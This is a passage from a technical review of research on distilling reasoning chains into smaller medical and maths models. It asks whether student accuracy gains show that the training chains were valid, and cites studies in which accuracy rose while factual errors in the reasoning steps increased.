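Answer filtering was the only check on individual training chains, and another experiment in the same paper suggests that it lets some errors through. To test robustness, Gao and colleagues attached some French concepts to their fifth-best match in the English list instead of the best. With ten concepts misplaced, the system's accuracy fell only from 77.4% to 75.5%. They present this as a strength, and it is one for a system that has to give answers, but it also means that the system can usually reach the right option from a list with several mistakes. If any of those mistakes carry over into the written response, a filter that checks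 only the final answer will keep them whenever that answer is right.

### What the physicians read

Gao and colleagues recruited four physicians, native speakers of Spanish, Chinese, Korean and Japanese, to compare answers from Med-CoReasoner and GPT-5.1. Each physician read 10 pairs without knowing which system had written which answer. The pairs came only from questions that both systems had answered correctly, so the physicians could not simply reward the right option.

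| Quality judged | Med-CoReasoner preferred | Tie | GPT-5.1 preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 52.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Soundness | 45.0% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Safety | 40.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Fit with local practice | 52.5% | 32.5% | 15.0% |

Soundness, meaning medical accuracy and clinical appropriateness, is the closest of the four criteria to validity. On soundness, the physicians preferred Med-CoReasoner in 18 pairs and GPT-5.1 in 11, with 11 ties. If the two systems were equally sound, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four. Gao and colleagues describe the clinical quality as comparable and put more weight on clarity and local fit.

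The physicians read answers to questions from MMLU-ProX. The training chains, which they did not examine, were GPT-5-mini's responses to questions from a different benchmark, MMedBench. Korean is not one of the training languages, and no physician read anything in French, where the students improved most. The physicians' verdicts were also relative, so a preferred answer can contain a false step if the other answer has a worse one.

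In a second task, each physician marked the correct and incorrect statements in both systems' answers to one further question. The Korean case was a man with frostbitten, blackened toes who had developed a fever, confusion and an infection spreading up his foot. GPT-5.1's answer was to give antibiotics first. Med-CoReasoner's answer was that the dead tissue had to be removed because antibiotics could not eliminate the source of the infection. The physician agreed with Med-CoReasoner's answer because antibiotics cannot penetrate dead tissue and delaying its removal increases mortality. One question per physician is too little data to estimate an error rate, but marking a few hundred of the training chains this way would have tested their validity directly.

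### Other medical studies

Med-CoReasoner is one of several projects that train a small medical model, the student, on reasoning chains written by larger models. Others include ReasonMed, MedReason and MedCaseReasoning, which draws on published case reports. Most of these projects aim to produce a good dataset or a good student, so judging the chains is secondary. They still tend to treat the student's score as a sign of how good the reasoning was.

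*MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an explicit distillation test. The team wanted every reasoning step to rest on an established fact, so they searched a knowledge graph, a database of links such as "this drug treats this disease", for the shortest paths between the terms in a question and the terms in its answer. GPT-4o then wrote a chain that followed the most relevant paths. They asked the model to answer the question from the chain and discarded the chain if the model failed, which left 32,682 of about 45,000 chains.

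Wu and colleagues compared each student with its untrained version and with a copy trained on chains from an earlier project, HuatuoGPT-o1. They show that one of the earlier chains, also generated by GPT-4o, wrongly dismisses early steroid treatment for a severe lung condition. Across eight tests, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 45.8% untrained, 49.9% with the HuatuoGPT-o1 chains and 51.2% with the MedReason chains. They cite these scores and a separate review by physicians from seven specialties as evidence that their method "produces higher-quality medical reasoning".

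The gain over the untrained model is 5.4 points, but three-quarters of it also appears with the rival chains, which Wu and colleagues consider less factual. The remaining 1.3 points might reflect better facts, or they might arise because the MedReason set is larger and the two sets do not cover the same questions. On MedQA, a test based on the US medical licensing exam, the students trained on the rival chains scored higher (70.2% against 68.4% for Llama, and 59.9% against 58.7% for a Mistral model). The Mistral model's most impressive result was a rise from 14.6% to 24.3% on the medical part of Humanity's Last Exam. That rise would be 10 questions on a test of 103, a length that fits the printed percentages, and the MedReason training data included other questions from the same exam.

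In *ReasonMed*, Sun, Qian and colleagues (2025) had three large models write nine reasoning chains for each of about 195,000 questions. Another model, given the correct answer, checked each chain for factual errors, overlooked options and steps that did not lead to the conclusion. If at least five chains passed, the researchers kept the best two. If two to four passed, GPT-4o-mini repaired the best two. For the hardest questions, a stronger model wrote or improved the chains. This produced 370,000 examples. In the June 2025 version, language models did all the filtering and scoring, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can make systematic errors.

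Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in three ways. It scored 69.1% after training on the full chains, 67.0% on short summaries of the chains, and 69.6% on both. This is a fair test of format because the three sets share the same questions and underlying reasoning. It cannot show whether checking and repairing the chains mattered, because they trained no model on the unrepaired chains. The headline gain of about 4 points is over the best earlier model of similar size, which was trained on entirely different data. They nonetheless write that the results "validate" their refinement of the data.

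One of the paper's examples shows that even the best-scoring of the three students can get physiology wrong. Asked about the kidney's filtering capillaries, this student, which was trained on both chains and summaries, explained that the fluid leaving the capillaries carries away "proteins, including red blood cells". Red cells are not proteins, and a healthy filter holds them back. At a slightly higher randomness setting, the same student gave a different answer for different reasons. These results come from a single question.

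In *MedThink*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2026) used reasoning chains to correct a student model's mistakes. They first trained the student on a teacher model's answers and explanations. The teacher then marked the student's answers and wrote a corrective chain for each wrong one, and the student trained again on these chains. The researchers compared the resulting student with the untrained student and with six other training strategies.

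The paper's headline numbers make its results look better than they are. The improvement of "up to 12.7%" is a 10-point rise, from 79 to 89, on one test. In the experiment on digestive diseases, the reported accuracy of 56.4% covers 955 questions, including 755 used in training. On the 200 test questions, the student trained with MedThink answered 116 correctly, compared with 112 for the untrained student and 118 and 122 for students trained with two simpler strategies. The experiments score only answers, so they don't test Su and colleagues' conclusion that the method improves the student's reasoning as well as its accuracy. Several of the other strategies made the student far worse. On one test, training on corrected answers alone reduced its accuracy from 23% to 3%, a drop that is very unlikely to reflect how medically sound the teacher's output was.

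### Correcting the facts and keeping the questions

*MedCoach* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that comes closer to isolating the truth of the steps. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, wrote a chain for each question. A second model, the "coach", split the question into smaller ones and found the passage of the chain that answered each. It then looked up related facts in a knowledge graph and rewrote the passages to agree with those facts.

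One student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on the smaller questions and the teacher's original chains. Another copy trained on the same material after the coach had rewritten it. The questions, teacher and training order were the same, so the rewriting is the main difference between the two. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Test | Teacher's original steps | Steps rewritten to fit the knowledge graph |
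|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 60.8 | 60.4 |
| MedQA | 67.6 | 71.8 |
| PubMedQA | 70.4 | 74.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (medical part) | 71.8 | 64.6 |
| GPQA (medical part) | 48.2 | 50.5 |
| Average | 63.8 | 64.3 |

Training on the teacher's plain chains raised the student's average from 58.2% to 62.5%. The rewriting added 0.6 points before rounding, but its effect on individual tests ranged from a 4.2-point gain to a 7.2-point loss. Li and colleagues suggest that the effect varied because the tests require different kinds of knowledge and the graph, which concentrates on precision medicine, suits some better than others. A further stage trained the student to prefer correct passages over deliberately falsified ones, which brought the average to 65.0%.

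So most of the improvement came before anyone corrected a fact. The accuracy figures fit at least two explanations. DeepSeek-R1's chains may have contained few errors, leaving the coach little to fix, or they may have contained many errors that had little effect on the student's score. Telling these explanations apart would require counting the false steps before and after the rewriting.

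## Do students trained on wrong reasoning also improve?

To find out how often invalid chains improve a student, researchers collect or create chains they know are wrong. They train a student on these chains and compare it with a student trained on correct chains and with the same model before training.

Most of these experiments use maths, because a program can mark the answers. In some, students train on reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, while in others the researchers scramble the steps or put false steps before a right answer.

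The results come as one of two percentages that sound alike. Let $A_0$ be the student's accuracy before training, $A_c$ its accuracy after training on correct chains, and $A_w$ its accuracy after training on corrupted ones. Then

$$\text{accuracy kept} = \frac{A_w}{A_c} \qquad\qquad \text{gain kept} = \frac{A_w - A_0}{A_c - A_0}$$

Suppose a student scores 60% untrained, 70% after training on correct chains and 63% after training on corrupted ones. The corrupted chains produce 90% of the accuracy that correct chains do, but only 30% of the gain. The 90% is misleadingly high because it includes what the student could do before training. Even the untrained student reaches 86% of the accuracy produced by correct chains. The share of the gain is the more relevant figure because the distillation test uses the gain as its evidence.

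### Chains that end in the wrong answer

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) used QwQ-32B-Preview as the teacher, a model that writes long chains of reasoning in which it tries an approach, checks it and often backtracks. They trained one copy of the student, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, on 4,618 chains that reached the right answer, and another copy on about as many that reached a wrong answer.

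Averaged over four sets of competition maths problems, the first student scored 66.3% and the second 63.1%. The results table lists the untrained model's average as 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%, a figure that also appears elsewhere in the paper. The second student, trained on wrong chains, therefore reached 95% of the first student's accuracy and 73% of its gain over the untrained model (67% using the printed average). The 3.2-point difference, which Li and colleagues stress is small, is about a quarter of the first student's gain.

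Even that quarter is uncertain, because one of the four tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems. The student trained on correct chains solved 12 of them and the other student solved 9. That three-problem difference accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points.

Yu, Liang and colleagues published a larger experiment in October 2026, in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had a small Qwen model write 16 chains for each of 3,000 maths problems. Of these 48,000 chains, 22,222 ended in the right answer and 25,778 in a wrong one. The researchers then trained four students on each set and tested them on five collections of maths problems. The table shows average accuracy in per cent with the standard loss.

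| Student | Untrained | Correct chains | Incorrect chains | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 97% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 79% |

Yu and colleagues report that students trained on incorrect chains achieved 97.7% of the accuracy and 94.7% of the gain of those trained on correct chains, across these runs and a second series with a different loss. The incorrect set was 16% larger, which may have helped slightly. It probably also contained more of the hard problems, since the teacher failed on those more often.

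Adding incorrect chains helped when correct ones were scarce. The smallest student averaged 20.4% after training on 512 correct chains, and 26.4% when the researchers added five times as many incorrect ones.

To find out what the students had learned, the researchers first tested the 4-billion-parameter student on its own training problems. It had seen only wrong answers to them, yet its accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, close to the 36.4% of the student that had seen right answers. So it had not simply memorised the wrong answers.

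In another experiment, Yu and colleagues selected problems that a student could already solve at least seven times out of eight, which gave 444 problems for an 8-billion-parameter student and 643 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Training on many chains for these few problems helped on new problems about as much as training on the 3,000 random ones. Because a student has few new facts to learn from problems it can already solve, they conclude that distillation mainly teaches a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and completing a long derivation. They call this the behavioural hypothesis.

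They also trained students on chains for science questions, which are closer to medical questions because they depend more on facts. On three tests outside maths, the 4-billion-parameter student's average rose from 23.4% to 37.6% with correct chains and to 38.5% with incorrect ones. The science chains also raised its maths score from 19.1% to 44.6% (correct) and 43.7% (incorrect), slightly more than the maths chains did. That improvement is hard to attribute to the science being true, since the incorrect chains produced nearly as much of it.

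However, the share of the gain kept will look high if the untrained student often fails to give a usable answer, because any fluent chain can teach it to finish and state one. This presumably happened on GPQA-Diamond, one of the science tests, where the untrained 4-billion-parameter student scored 16.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Part of its later gain would then come from learning to give an answer that the marking program could use. The Llama model was the only one of the four already tuned to follow instructions, and it kept the least of its gain with the standard loss (79%, though 95% with the other). Li and colleagues' student had also been tuned this way, and it kept 73%.

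Wrong chains help much less on some tasks than on others. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small students on human solutions, on model-written chains with right answers, and on model-written chains with wrong ones. On competition problems, even students trained on wrong chains did better than those trained on human solutions. Chandra and colleagues attribute this partly to the chains being closer to the student's own way of writing. But on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, three students that started near zero reached 34% to 38% with correct chains and only 16% to 21% with wrong ones. This may be because a wrong Countdown chain never shows the student a combination that works.

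### Random numbers inside the steps

A chain of reasoning with a wrong final answer may contain only one mistake. To corrupt the steps themselves, Li and colleagues replaced some of the digits in their correct chains with random ones, producing statements such as "1+1=3".

With 50% of the digits replaced, the student averaged 64.2%. With 70% replaced, it still scored 62.0%, keeping about 64% of the gain. With all of them replaced, it fell to 2.7%, far below the untrained model.

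The collapse may be so sudden because the right digit remains the most common one in its place until every digit is random. A random digit matches the original one time in ten. If the replacements were independent, about 37% of the digits were still right when 70% were replaced, while each of the nine wrong digits appeared in about 7% of cases. A student that learns the most common digit would therefore still learn the right one. Once every digit is random, all ten are equally common, and the student can't learn which one is right. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

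If this explanation is correct, the experiment is a poor guide to medical errors. Random mistakes vary in direction, so they cancel out over thousands of examples. A teacher that has the ferritin rule backwards makes the same mistake every time, and repeated mistakes of that kind don't cancel out.

### Steps in the wrong order

Li and colleagues also disrupted how the steps fit together without editing the steps themselves. They shuffled steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems, but always kept the worked solution at the end of the training example intact. The table shows the student's average accuracy in per cent. For comparison, accuracy was 66.3 with intact chains and 54.2 for the untrained model.

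| Share of steps changed | Shuffled | Deleted | Replaced with steps from other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 62.3 | 62.3 | 63.7 |
| 67% | 57.2 | 53.5 | 52.0 |
| 100% | 56.1 | 49.5 | 44.5 |

Heavy damage of this kind destroys most or all of the gain. Shorter chains can't fully explain the loss, because replacing steps did the most harm and kept the chains at roughly their original length. The replacement steps all came from chains with correct answers. The students learned the style of reasoning without learning to connect the steps. After training on fully shuffled chains, one student opened over 92% of its responses with something like "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider.

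Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content hardly does, but the first row of the table fits this conclusion less well. When a third of the steps came from other problems, the student kept 78% of the gain, slightly more than with wrong answers. A researcher who saw only that student's improvement would have no reason to suspect that a third of the steps were unrelated to the problem.

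A year earlier, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, had found that the effect of scrambling the chain depends on whether it comes before or after the answer. Their students were three small models, and the questions came from three common-sense question sets. They placed the chain before the answer in some training examples and after it in others, then shuffled the words of each chain. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the nine combinations of student and question set. Students trained on answers alone averaged 64.9%.

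| Position of the chain | Normal chain | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 69.9 | 32.7 |
| After the answer | 73.2 | 72.0 |

Students trained on reasoning chains with scrambled words kept 86% of the gain when the chain came after the answer. In that order, the student answers before writing the gibberish, so the gibberish can't harm the answer. When the chain comes first, the student has to write gibberish at test time and then answer based on it.

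Wadhwa and colleagues then kept only the few words in each chain that most influenced the answer. Students trained with these words placed after the answer improved about as much as those trained on whole chains, even when the words were shuffled. Words chosen using an older, general measure of similarity in meaning produced almost no gain. The helpful words seem to be those that link a particular question to its answer. The ferritin chain contains many such words ("heavy periods", "small red cells", "iron"), and they are the same whether ferritin is described as rising or falling.

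The most extreme result comes from an experiment with mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. The reasoning chains were records of searches by A\*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising squares first, so a program could check every step. For one set of models, the researchers swapped the chains between mazes, so that each example had the right path for its own maze but a search record from a different one.

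On mazes of the kind used in training, a model trained only on paths solved 10.0%, one trained with the right chains solved 79.9%, and one trained with swapped chains solved 83.3%. In a second series with more irregular mazes, the model trained with swapped chains solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the one trained with the right chains. The models trained with swapped chains never wrote a valid search record.

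This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that steps from other problems ruined the student's performance. But each maze chain was coherent, and all of them were irrelevant to their problems. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the chains, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share swapped approached 100%. They infer that consistency matters more than meaning. Perhaps a model can learn to ignore the chains if they are always irrelevant, but not if they are only sometimes irrelevant. These models were also learning a single narrow task from scratch, with a program as the teacher, so the result may not carry over to a student that already knows a lot. However, Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results from fine-tuning an existing 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

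### False steps before a right answer

Answer filtering would remove the wrong-answer chains above. A flawed chain that passes the filter is more like the ferritin chain, which contains a false step but ends correctly. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) used rules to build chains of this type in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*.

Each question came with a text that contained the answer. One question was where else Morus Hasratyan worked while he was employed at Haigazian University, and its text lists ten jobs and memberships with dates. The first step of a true chain classifies the question (the two jobs are related by "during"), and the second picks out the relevant fact (he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975). For the false chain, the researchers chose a wrong classification and an irrelevant fact but kept the right answer. The table shows accuracy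 in per cent on three sets of questions.

| Questions | Student | Answers only | True steps | False steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama 8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO QA | Qwen3 1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO QA | Llama 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI QA | Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
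| bAbI QA | Llama 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Students trained on false steps did better than those trained on true steps in three of the seven rows and worse in the other four. The paper relies most on the first two rows, but the larger Llama student showed the opposite ranking on the same questions.

The comparison with answers alone is more troubling for the distillation test. True steps produced a gain over answers alone in only two rows, one of them by 0.3 points, while false steps did so in three. If those were the real frequencies, a gain would slightly lower the odds that the steps were true. Seven overlapping cases are far too few to estimate them, but there is no sign here that a gain separates true steps from false ones. Both kinds of steps looked successful when compared with the untrained models, which mostly scored under 10%.

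Students may improve after training on false chains because they learn to base their answers on something other than the reasoning they write. The small Qwen student, for example, responded to the Hasratyan question with the wrong relation and an irrelevant job in Lisbon, but then gave the right answer, the museum. The experiment is harder to interpret because, on MARCO, students trained on the wrong passages later picked out the right passage more often than students trained on the right ones (52.5% against 40.6% for Qwen). Either the false chains were less false than intended, or the scoring of that step was too generous.

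Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate how easy chains were to follow. Each person saw either long chains from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of them, explanations of them, or the true rule-built chains. On a five-point scale, the R1 chains averaged 3.4 for clarity and the rule-built ones about 4.8. People also found the R1 chains much more tiring to read. Yet the R1 chains produced the most accurate student in most cases, and the rule-built chains produced the least accurate. A chain can therefore be good for training a student even if a human checker struggles with it.

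### How wrong were the wrong chains?

It would be a mistake to conclude from all this that truth makes no difference. Many of the "incorrect" chains in these experiments were mostly correct. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the problem is to multiply a long row of fractions:

$$\frac{8}{4}\cdot\frac{12}{8}\cdot\frac{16}{12}\cdots\frac{2008}{2004}$$

Nearly everything cancels, leaving 2008/4, or 502. The incorrect chain identifies the pattern, writes out the terms and cancels them correctly, but it starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and ends with 503/2. A student could still learn almost everything it needs from that chain. Yu and colleagues accept this limitation and write that their conclusion applies mainly to localised errors, not to "a complete collapse of reasoning".

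*Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026), a paper by a different group, compared wrong-answer chains that had many valid steps with ones that had few. It added each kind to a set of chains with right answers. All four students improved on GSM8K, by 0.6 to 1.5 points, when the added chains had many valid steps, and all four got worse when they had few. The differences are small (0.6 points is 8 questions), but they go the same way for every student. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that the share of valid steps affects what a student learns, independently of the final answer.

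Correct chains also tend to work better than incorrect ones. They did better in seven of the eight maths comparisons by Yu, Liang and colleagues, counting both versions of the loss. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) studied the recurring patterns of wording and structure in successful chains. *Stepwise-Querying* summarises their results as showing that artificial chains with these patterns improved students even when they led to wrong answers, but that the versions with right answers worked better. Chandra and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Havrilla and Iyer that many isolated slips in the training data do models little harm, but even a few logical errors that spoil all the later steps make them worse.

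### What the test can detect

The distillation test can detect some kinds of bad reasoning. If most of the steps in a set of chains do not follow from one another, or the numbers in them are noise, a student that has to write such chains before answering will usually fail to improve. A gain is therefore good evidence against these faults, at least when the student starts from a decent level. It is also some evidence that the chains match their problems, although the maze models are an exception.

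A gain is much weaker evidence that the individual steps are true. In the maths experiments of Yu, Liang and colleagues, correct chains beat incorrect ones by an average of 0.9 points, while the average gain over the untrained model was about 19. Switching to the other loss function alone changed their smallest student's score by 4.2 points. A researcher can't tell from one student's 19-point gain whether its training chains ended in right or wrong answers, let alone whether one step in ten was false.

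It is uncertain how far this applies to medicine. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers falsified the medical facts in a set of chains, kept the right answers and trained a student on the result. The MedCoach comparison corrected facts instead of falsifying them, which changed the average by 0.6 points. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports on corrupting medical chains while models answer questions, not during training. Across 14 models and four medical benchmarks, corrupting the chain left accuracy unchanged in the median case, and asking for a chain gave no better results than asking for the answer directly.

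If medical models depend this little on the chains they write, a student could plausibly learn to write false ones without scoring lower. This is a guess, because training on a false statement changes the model itself, whereas a corrupted chain at test time is only something it reads. Medical exams also test recall of facts more than competition maths does. False steps could therefore lower scores more than they did for the maths students, if the exam covers the same facts. They could also lower scores less, since a student can often pick the right option by association.

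## Can answers improve while the reasoning gets worse?

The experiments with wrong chains varied what the teacher wrote and measured the student's answers. Jiang, Peng and colleagues instead kept a good teacher, trained a student on medical questions in the ordinary way, and checked the steps the student wrote. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* reports that the student's answers improved while its step error rate, the share of judged steps that contain a factual error, rose from 31% to 50%.

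### The training and the answers

The teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2 and the student was Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. For each of 10,178 training questions from MedQA, the exam-style test described earlier, the researchers collected two reasoning chains from the teacher that reached the right answer. If the teacher failed five times in a row, they showed it the answer. They then trained the student on these 20,356 chains with LoRA.

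On the 1,273 test questions, training raised the student's accuracy from 72.9% to 76.3% when it gave one answer per question. The researchers also had it answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer. By this majority vote, it got 951 questions right before training and 1,070 after, a rise from 74.7% to 84.1%. The gain from training was therefore 3.4 points with single answers and 9.3 points with majority voting.

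The student also became better calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The average gap between the student's confidence and its accuracy fell from 9.6 points to 3.4. The distillation succeeded by the measures researchers usually report.

### Judging the steps

For the audit, Jiang and colleagues took the first of the 64 chains for each question. A program split each chain into steps at numbered lines, such as "2." or "Step 2", or at paragraph breaks if the chain had no numbered list. It dropped headings and short fragments and kept at most 12 steps per chain.

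The judge was another language model, Kimi-K2.6. For each step, it was given the question, the options, the correct answer and the step itself, without the rest of the chain. It was instructed to ignore tone, fluency and confidence and decide only whether the medical content was wrong. It labeled each step "correct", "error" or "uncertain", and the step error rate excludes the uncertain steps. Because the judge evaluated each step without the others, the rate measures whether steps are true, not whether they support the conclusion.

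The researchers also trained a second copy of the student on chains from a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B. The table shows the verdicts for all the chains they audited on the full test.

| Writer of the chains | Correct steps | Wrong steps | Step error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 7,081 | 3,117 | 30.6% |
| Student trained by Qwen3-14B | 4,749 | 3,312 | 41.1% |
| Student trained by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4,058 | 4,113 | 50.3% |
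| DeepSeek-V3.2 itself | 5,700 | 1,194 | 17.3% |

After training on DeepSeek's chains, the student made more mistakes even though its chains were shorter. The average number of wrong steps per chain rose from 2.4 to 3.2, while the number of correct steps fell from 5.6 to 3.2. Shorter chains would have raised the error rate even if the number of mistakes had stayed the same, but they don't account for the whole increase. In a question-by-question comparison of the student before and after training, the error rate rose by an average of 16.1 points (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 17.7).

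Many of the wrong steps sounded plausible. They named the right kind of disease but overstated an association or ruled out an alternative for a false reason, much as the ferritin chain reaches iron deficiency with a backwards rule. Steps with cautious words such as "may" were more likely to be wrong, both before and after training, but the student used such words about as often after training as before. A reader who relied on them to spot errors would not have noticed that the overall error rate had risen.

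### Could the judge be at fault?

The untrained student often wrote numbered outlines and the trained one wrote smoother prose, so a judge biased against prose could have produced the whole result. To check this, Jiang and colleagues had Kimi rewrite the outlines as prose and the prose as outlines, keeping the content, and then judge the steps again. They also tried other ways of cutting the chains and hid the correct answer from the judge. Each check used 500 questions.

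| Version of the audit | Average rise in step error rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Main audit | 16.1 |
| Writing styles swapped | 18.6 |
| Chains cut into groups of sentences | 13.4 |
| Chains cut every fixed number of words | 15.2 |
| Correct answer hidden from the judge | 14.2 |

Hiding the answer from the judge weakened one of the paper's more striking findings. In the main audit, where the judge saw the answer, the error rate for steps that propose or weigh a diagnosis rose from 31.1% to 61.8%. With the answer hidden, it rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, and the question-by-question rise was not statistically significant. A judge that sees the answer may mark a reasonable hypothesis as false just because it turned out not to be the diagnosis.

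The teacher's hints were another possible cause, since showing a teacher the answer had done much harm in the competition maths experiment. About 870 chains, or 4% of the training set, came from questions where the teacher had seen the answer. The researchers trained the student again without these chains, and its step error rate still rose by 11.8 points. They trained each student only once, so the difference between 11.8 and 16.1 could be due to chance.

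Two other judges, GLM-4-32B and Hunyuan-A13B, give weaker support. Each found a 7.7-point rise in the error rate on the steps it judged, but they gave no verdict on more than half of the steps. If all the skipped steps were correct, the rises shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 points. The two judges also put the trained student's error rate at 17% and 26%, far below Kimi's estimate of 50%. The exact rate depends on the judge, and Jiang and colleagues base their argument on the increase instead.

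The best check came from two clinicians. Each labelled the same 450 steps, 150 each from the untrained student, the trained student and the teacher, without knowing which model had written a step or how Kimi had labelled it. The researchers had sampled separately from the steps Kimi had passed and the steps it had flagged, so they reweighted the clinicians' labels to match the actual proportions. Training raised the error rate by 13.0 points according to one clinician's labels and 12.9 according to the other's. Both clinicians' labels gave the teacher the lowest error rate. Most of the trained student's steps that they marked wrong were medically false or clinically critical (48 of 53 for one clinician and 54 of 56 for the other).

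The near-identical figures are less precise than they look. The clinicians agreed on 82% of the labels, but they read the same steps, so an unrepresentative sample would have skewed both their results. With 150 steps per model, the margin of error could be around 10 points. Still, the clinicians could not have favoured either version of the student, and they found a rise about as large as the one Kimi found.

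### Why the answers improved anyway

To see where the extra right answers came from, Jiang and colleagues looked at the untrained student's 64 votes on each question and ranked the right option by its share of them. If it ranked first, the student already had the question right by majority vote.

| Right option's rank before training | Questions | Change in its vote share, in points | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Rise in step error rate, in points |
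|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 951 | −2.2 | 0 | 40 | 15.1 |
| Second | 196 | +28.0 | 123 | 0 | 19.3 |
| Third | 56 | +20.2 | 21 | 0 | 20.4 |
| Fourth | 22 | +27.5 | 8 | 0 | 23.0 |
| No votes | 48 | +18.5 | 7 | 0 | 14.0 |

After training, the student correctly answered 159 questions that it had previously gotten wrong, and missed 40 that it had previously gotten right. For 123 of those 159 questions, the right option had ranked second before training.

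A few votes can change the result of a majority vote. Suppose the untrained student answers the anaemia question 64 times, giving thalassaemia (another cause of small red cells) 30 times, iron deficiency 26 times and something else 8 times. If three of the thalassaemia answers change to iron deficiency, the student's majority answer becomes correct by 29 votes to 27. The vote counts only final answers, so the result is the same whether or not the chains describe ferritin correctly.

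Across all questions, the right option's share of the vote rose by only 4.7 points, or about three votes in 64, while majority-vote accuracy rose by twice as much. But on the runner-up questions, the average shift was about 18 votes, a substantial change in how the student answers them.

The ranking also exaggerates the pattern somewhat. With four options, a student can put the right one second by guessing, so "runner-up" does not always mean the student had almost learned the answer. Also, if researchers sort questions by one model's mistakes, any model that makes different mistakes will do better on the questions the first one missed and worse on those it got right. But if the two models were equally good, this effect would produce about as many losses as rescues, so it can't explain the surplus of 119.

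The step error rate (last column of the table) rose in every group, including the one with most of the rescues. The student's answers improved on the same kinds of questions where its steps got worse.

Before writing any steps, the untrained student gave an average probability of 0.75 to the option it would eventually choose. After training, this fell to 0.64, and the student settled on its answer slightly later in the chain. This is evidence against the idea that the trained student picks an option first and then writes a chain to justify it.

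Experiments in maths suggest that vote shifting is common, but that distillation can also do more. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, had a student with 1.5 billion parameters try each training problem 256 times. They dropped the problems it never solved and trained it on a stronger model's correct solutions to the rest, to add as little new knowledge as possible. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, mostly because it became more reliable on problems it had already solved fairly often. After training, it failed every attempt at 7 of the 18 test problems it had previously solved only one to four times in 256 tries.

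DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size was trained on far more data and improved on problems of every difficulty. With 256 tries per problem, it solved 70.0% of the problems in a 2025 maths competition at least once, compared with 56.7% for the untrained model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar advantage for the 7-billion-parameter version. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a student can solve only when it brings new knowledge. On MedQA, the distilled student correctly answered only 7 of the 48 questions for which it had never sampled the right option before, so most of its gain seems to come from questions it could already sometimes answer.

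### Right answers with wrong steps

Answer filtering is the standard way to clean a training set. To test how much it would help, Jiang and colleagues looked at the 784 questions that the untrained and trained students both answered correctly in the audited chain. A filter would have kept all of these chains, but their step error rate rose from 22.1% before training to 37.5% after, and the average number of wrong steps per chain rose from 1.8 to 2.3.

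Keeping only the chains that reach the right answer does remove some of the worst reasoning. On the 207 questions that both versions got wrong, the trained student's step error rate was 74.8%. Filtering all of its chains this way would lower the rate from 50.3% to 40.5%. Developers often train the next model on the last one's output. A dataset filtered this way would contain only right answers, but about two in five of its judged steps would be false by Kimi's labels.

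A false step can pass the filter if later steps correct for it or if it concerns an option that was wrong anyway. For example, a student might rule out thalassaemia for a bad reason and still be right to rule it out.

Solutions with right answers can contain errors even when the questions aren't multiple choice, so lucky guesses among the options are not the whole explanation. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions from three of the leading models of early 2026 to hard physics questions that required an exact answer. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained at least one false statement. When the researchers gave automatic judges the correct answer, the judges caught many more of the errors in solutions with wrong answers, but there was no sign that they caught more in solutions with right ones. Knowing the answer therefore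 helped the judges mainly with solutions that a filter for correct answers would have removed anyway.

### Where the pattern stops

Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other students and other tests. The table gives single-answer accuracy and step error rate in per cent, before and after training. The MedQA rows cover samples of 500 questions.

| Student | Test | Accuracy | Step error rate |
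|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | MedQA | 71.6 → 74.4 | 29.7 → 49.7 |
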